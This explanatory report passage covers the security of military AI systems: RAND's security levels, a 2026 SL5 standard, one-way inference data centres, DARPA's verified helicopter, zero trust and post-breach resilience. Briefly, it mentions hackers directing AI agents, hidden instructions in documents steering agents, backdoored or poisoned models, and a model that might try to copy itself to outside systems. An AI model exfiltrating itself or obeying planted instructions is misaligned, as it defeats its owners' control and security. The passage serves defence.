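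Leading states have advantages that agents cannot give criminals, such as access to undersea cables, an employee inside a weapons company or the protection of a country that refuses to extradite them. These states' hacking units can combine agents with these advantages and with experienced operators who notice when an agent is wrong. The units can also run models on their own computers, where no company can switch them off. Anthropic noticed the hackers in the 2025 campaign and closed their accounts, but the unattended system that Google found already used some locally hosted models. So the leading units probably remain well ahead against hard targets, while many more attackers can reach easy ones.

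However, the leading units could lose some of their stockpiled zero-days. A zero-day that would once have stayed secret for seven years is much less useful if a software maker's agent can find it in an afternoon. Large cloud and software companies stand to gain the most, because they own the source code and can patch millions of machines quickly.

Weapon systems are in a worse position. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, said that the time between someone finding a flaw and an attacker exploiting it could shrink from years to hours or minutes (InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026)). Suppose an exploit used to appear 30 days after a patch and now appears after one. An owner who installs patches in 21 days used to be safe from it and is now exposed for 20 days. An owner who needs 180 days used to be exposed for 150 days and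 is now exposed for 179. For the slow owner, the greater danger is that agents find more flaws and that more attackers can exploit each one.

Some weapons are partly protected. Their software is often not public, so an attacker has to steal a copy before an agent can search it for flaws, and the weapons may not be connected to the internet. The armed force or its contractor has the source code and could search it first, but testing and installing each patch would still be slow. An armed force that bought agents to find flaws without speeding up these steps would mostly get a longer list of known, unpatched flaws. An enemy who stole that list could skip much of the research.

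## Defences designed for state attackers

A weapon that takes six months to patch can still be fairly safe if no single flaw gives an intruder access to anything important. Most defences against professional hacking units are designed to achieve this by removing connections, dividing systems into parts, and keeping the parts that everything else depends on small enough to check.

### RAND's five security levels

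RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match its scale of attackers. A system at SL3 should stop large criminal groups and most insiders. One at SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading states, and one at SL5 should have a plausible chance of stopping their top-priority operations. The lower levels mostly require common good practice, and RAND thinks most leading AI developers might already follow it.

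At SL3 the owner of a model keeps the weights on a few closely watched machines and gives few employees access. Users send questions through an interface that returns answers but never the weights. The owner can still buy ordinary chips, firewalls and operating systems, and mostly trust their makers. At SL5 the owner can't rely on ordinary products in this way, because a state may hold zero-days for several of them or alter a chip before delivery. The state may also recruit an administrator, or read secrets from the faint radio signals that computers give off. The owner therefore needs an isolated network, inspected hardware and shielded rooms, and must ensure that no employee can handle the weights alone.

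Commercial AI companies find isolation especially hard because, as RAND points out, their customers expect constant online access to their models. An armed force has fewer users and could accept more inconvenience.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that no private company can reach SL5 alone. Companies have no counterintelligence powers, and each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, concludes that the data centres now being built are not on track to resist advanced states. It also notes that foreign hackers frequently breach high-security government systems, so government help would not guarantee protection.

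### The 2026 standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. It covers the theft of models and research, and sabotage, including the poisoning of training data. It treats a model that might try to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against that for later drafts.

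The draft adapts 43 controls from NIST's general catalogue, in ten families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | 11 | Two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites |
| Supply chain | 9 | Physical inspection of critical hardware before use |
| Acquisition | 5 | Security features written into contracts for AI chips |
| Integrity | 5 | Chips that refuse unsigned code |
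| Access | 4 | Two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights |
| Physical protection | 3 | Double doors that stop one person following another in |
| Personnel | 3 | Five levels of vetting |
| Configuration | 1 | Only approved programs near the weights |
| Device identification | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to each other |
| Programme management | 1 | A team that looks for insider threats |

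The whole network has no connection to the outside. Within it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. Researchers try out new code elsewhere on the network.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. With a cap of 100 kilobits a second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about five years, but the enclave could still send out about 2,000 words of text a second. The cap works even if nobody notices the thief. It would do little to protect a 100-megabyte model meant for a drone, which a thief could copy out in just over two hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method only suits models much larger than their output.

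The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Buyers must request security features before a chip's design is final, and shielding is hard to add to an existing building. The protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relies partly on the host computer's processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attack. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That may be late for the intended use, since OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The task force's parent organisation also thinks SL5 will probably arrive too late on the present path (Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

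Some of the hardest problems remain unsolved. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and say that the best available tools for spotting poisoned data are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. The Pentagon's experience with contractors who scored their own compliance is a good reason to use an outside inspector instead.

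### Data centres that only run models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes something narrower, a site that runs finished models but doesn't train them. Its design has four main features:

- Partitions divide the system, so that an intruder in one part cannot freely reach the next.
- Data diodes connect the parts. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other.
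- Engineers build components for this one purpose and leave out every feature the site does not need.
- They use formal verification, or mathematical proof, to check the most important components and the rules for passing data between partitions.

A site that answers questions needs at least two one-way links, one for incoming questions and one for outgoing answers. An intruder who hid a program in a question would get no reply over the same link, which makes exploring the system much harder. The outgoing link could still leak secrets, so it needs a strict format and a low capacity.

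RAND says that engineers can build such a site today with proven technology, while the SL5 Task Force is still waiting for better chips. The two views are compatible because a site that runs fixed software is much easier to protect than a laboratory where researchers change code every day. RAND's claim has not yet been tested in practice, and its next step is a detailed design and a prototype.

The design is inconvenient to use. RAND lists the main constraints as limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices for an AI data centre defending against a state. Its users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions, and few people would work on site. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a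 general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

Fixed software also conflicts with Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release. An armed force could run the newest models on ordinary systems and keep the isolated site for a few tested ones. Isolation doesn't ensure that a model's answers are true, however. A document with hidden instructions could still pass through a data diode, and any backdoor in the model would remain.

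NIST's first contribution, the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026; SP 800-239), is more modest. It divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and compares the centre's weaknesses with those of scientific supercomputers. The draft was open for comment until September 25. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and the supply chain to other work, and does not bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve.

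### What a drone or command post could use

Shielded rooms and guards can't protect a drone in the field, and the enemy may capture it. Its owner can encrypt the model's weights and have the hardware erase the key when somebody opens the case, though a good laboratory may still find a way around this. The owner is safer assuming that the enemy will eventually learn what a captured model can do, and giving each drone only the model it needs.

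Other measures are easier to use at the front. A drone can be set up to reject unsigned software, run very few programs and keep its radio separate from its flight controls. A command post could run a model on its own computers and receive maps and intelligence by one-way broadcast. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) argue in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* that such a receive-only terminal gives attackers fewer ways in. Their evidence is a formal argument rather than a field trial, and they have filed a provisional patent application for parts of the design.

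Such a terminal would also be hard to locate, because it doesn't transmit. But staff could not use it to request a missing file or send out its results, so the command post would still need ordinary radios for its orders. An enemy could also jam the broadcast, and the staff might not know what they had missed.

### The helicopter that a red team could not take over

Testing checks a program on some of its possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. A 64-bit command has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

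DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) is the best-known test of verified software on military vehicles. In 2013 its red team attacked the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the team gained enough access to have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

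The researchers started with a hobbyist's quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, as DARPA's *HACMS* describes. They then applied the same methods to the helicopter, where Boeing's own engineers did most of the work. The helicopter has a flight computer that steers it and a mission computer that communicates with the ground and runs the camera. On the mission computer they installed seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 10,000 lines of code. Mathematicians had proved that seL4 keeps programs apart. One of the proofs says, in simplified form:

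If the policy gives program A no right to change program B, then no action by A changes B.

Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, lists what the HACMS researchers proved about the system as a whole: programs could not corrupt memory, the vehicle was protected against malformed or unauthenticated messages, and it would act on the authenticated messages it received. The researchers did not prove every line correct. They wrote much of the new code in a language that rules out common errors, which is a weaker guarantee.

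Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed to break in, even though it had the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. The researchers then gave the team control of the camera's partition, as though it had already broken in, and it could not get out of that partition.

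In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while hostile camera software and a virus from a maintenance technician's USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack damaged some subsystems but didn't affect the flight. DARPA says two test pilots were at the controls, but Klein and colleagues say the helicopter flew itself and the safety pilot touched nothing. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reported that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to take over the quadcopter in August 2021.

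Six weeks with the source code is a far harder test than most in GAO's study of American weapons, where one team had 41 hours. A state could spend years, but extra time would not help it break a correct proof. It would do better to attack something the proofs left out:

- Jamming. Nobody can prove that a radio message will arrive. The designers could only decide what the aircraft should do when the link fails.
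- Stolen identities. The helicopter obeys any authorised user, even one who orders it to crash.
- The flight computer. On the Little Bird it ran a commercial operating system without such proofs, and relied on the mission computer to keep attackers away.
- Timing. A program may reveal secrets through how long it takes to respond, which seL4's proofs don't cover.

### Why a proof does not reach the learned model

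Proving a program correct requires an exact specification, and nobody can write an exact specification of a tank in terms of pixels. Researchers can prove narrower statements about some models, for instance that no change below a certain size to one particular photograph will alter the model's answer. Such a proof does not show that the answer was right, and it does not cover physical disguises such as a net or a cardboard box.

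HACMS avoided this difficulty because the camera was not critical, so the researchers could treat its software as hostile and isolate it. On a drone that finds its own targets, the camera's AI model has to influence where the drone flies or what it attacks. A microkernel can stop the model from rewriting the flight software, but it can't stop the flight software from acting on a false position, because the model is supposed to send it positions.

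Engineers can still put a small verified program between the model and the controls. It could block any weapon release that lacks a signed order, whatever the model outputs. A rule against flying outside an agreed area is harder to guarantee, because the program relies on the drone's navigation, which an enemy may have spoofed. The most useful rules are therefore those the program can check without relying on a sensor or a learned model.

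### Zero trust

Older networks check people at the entrance and then mostly trust them inside. Under zero trust, managers assume that an enemy has already got in, as DefenseScoop's *DOD aiming to accelerate zero trust adoption schedule* (2024) explains, and keep checking users and devices. When a logistics officer wants to see a list of munitions, it might work like this:

1. The officer logs in with a password and a physical key.
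2. The laptop shows that it is a known device, with its patches installed and its monitoring software running.
3. A policy server checks whether the officer's job requires this list, and whether the time and place make sense.
4. The server opens a connection to that one application. The rest of the network stays out of reach.
5. Software records what the officer does, and the server can end the connection if, for example, the laptop starts looking for other machines.

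These checks would hinder a group like Volt Typhoon, which relies on real accounts and moves from machine to machine. Dividing the network helps even if the barriers between its parts are imperfect. In an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder may reach them all. If the owner divides it into 50 groups of 20, and the intruder has a 10 per cent chance of getting from the first group into each of the others, the intruder reaches about 118 machines on average.

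The policy server is an attractive target, however, because whoever controls it can approve any request. Hackers reportedly reached a shared layer of this kind in Cloud One. If a hidden instruction tells an AI agent to read a file it has permission to read, the request will look valid at every step. The owner can limit the harm by giving an agent access only to what its current task requires.

### Will the Pentagon meet its deadline?

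The Pentagon wants its unclassified and secret IT systems to reach "target level" zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2027 (September 30, 2027). The target consists of 91 activities, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*.

In February 2025 officials said that the department's 58 components had completed 14 per cent of the target-level activities (U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*). That was a little over two years after the strategy came out, with 31 months left, so the components would have to work about five times as fast to finish on time. They should speed up somewhat, since planning and buying come first, but no newer department-wide figure appears to be public.

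Other evidence suggests that the deadline will be difficult to meet. The DoD Inspector General examined 11 of the components' 45 plans and found that only seven had all the required elements. GAO found that four major business IT programmes had no plan for zero trust by 2027. In November 2026, less than a year before the deadline, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network, was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity system (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). DISA calls such a system "the critical first layer" of zero trust.

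Civilian agencies have similar trouble. In November GAO reported that only five of 22 had addressed all the federal guidance it checked.

Lieutenant General Stanton, who heads DISA and the Cyber Defense Command, said it is "a dream" to give a command such a complex new network and expect it to work without training the people who run it (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). A badly configured policy server could lock troops out of data during a battle, so commanders under pressure may be tempted to loosen the access rules.

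Even if the Pentagon meets the deadline, much will remain unprotected. Resnick (2025), who ran the zero trust office, gave a provisional date of 2030 for operational technology, such as the controls of power and water systems. A more demanding "advanced" level would follow in 2032 for IT and about 2033 for operational technology. Weapon systems were among the areas left for future work, though Congress had included them in the 2022 defence act's instructions for the strategy.

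### Continuing after a breach

Resnick described target-level zero trust as the ability to "contain the adversary", according to the DoD CIO. Containing an intruder is one part of resilience, which means continuing the mission after some defences have failed. Resilience for military AI has several other parts.

An owner has to notice that a model has gone wrong. In the earlier drone example, detecting a small rise in errors required about 480 independently identified vehicles. A unit could collect these by flying its drones over its own vehicles, whose positions it knows. This would take 24 days at 20 vehicles a day, or about five days at 100 a day. It would reveal a general loss of accuracy, but probably not a backdoor.

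Recovery requires clean copies that an intruder cannot reach. When the NotPetya malware struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped nearly all the servers that controlled access to the company's network. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk rebuilt the system from its data. An armed force can protect its AI models by storing earlier versions of their weights offline. It should also keep the training data and records of where the data came from, in case it has to retrain a model.

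People also need a way to work without the AI. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because of concern about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. Targeting staff could likewise do some exercises without Maven, which would show commanders how many fewer targets the staff can handle without it. The fallback is useful only if it does not depend on the same cloud, login system or data as the software it replaces. Maintaining it also costs money that commanders would often rather spend on the newer system.

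An owner can also limit the damage from one compromised system. In Harper's report, Stanton gave the example of a corps commander who may accept risky data on the corps' own network, but the data must pass a security check before it enters SIPRNet, the military's main secret network. A similar rule for AI could cap the number of strikes one program may propose in an hour. The cap would give officers time to notice a sudden flood of false targets, but it would also slow them down during a real attack.

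Resilience helps most against sabotage and corrupted data. It cannot undo theft, because an enemy who has copied the weights or the training data keeps them even if the owner restores the network quickly. A sensible armed force would therefore put its strongest isolation around the assets whose loss would do the most harm, and design the rest to fail safely.

### Agreements between states

States could also agree not to attack certain systems. In 2015 a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in peacetime. Under these norms, states should not attack other countries' computer emergency response teams or intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. All UN members endorsed the norms in 2021, and in July 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum to discuss them.

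These norms do little to protect military AI. They don't forbid spying, and their protection of public services doesn't cover an enemy's targeting system. They are hard to apply even to Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American utilities, because the hackers gained access but are not known to have damaged anything. Russia endorsed the norms and then, according to Western governments, disabled modems across Europe in the Viasat attack.

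A narrower agreement might have a better chance. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the major powers agree to keep hackers out of each other's nuclear command systems. Each side has a selfish reason to comply, because an enemy who finds intruders there may think an attack is coming or lose control of its own weapons. But James Acton pointed out in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some satellites and command networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that wants to win a conventional war has good reasons to attack them, and its opponent may take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Moving nuclear functions onto separate networks would make it clearer which systems are off limits, but it would also show an enemy where to find them.

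Compliance with a ban on hacking is hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but an exploit is a file that fits on a memory card, and a promise not to use it leaves nothing to inspect. Inspectors who searched a nuclear command network for intruders would learn the network's secrets. A victim who finds an intruder often can't prove who it was, and may not want to reveal how it found out. Spies and saboteurs use the same access, so a ban on attacks alone would let both sides keep hackers in place. A ban on all access would also forbid the spying that each side uses to reassure itself about the other's intentions.

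The 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama on commercial theft shows that even an apparent success is hard to judge. The security company FireEye found that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer companies by 2016, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Other pressures on Chinese hackers, or better concealment, may explain some of the decline. US officials later accused China of breaking its promise.
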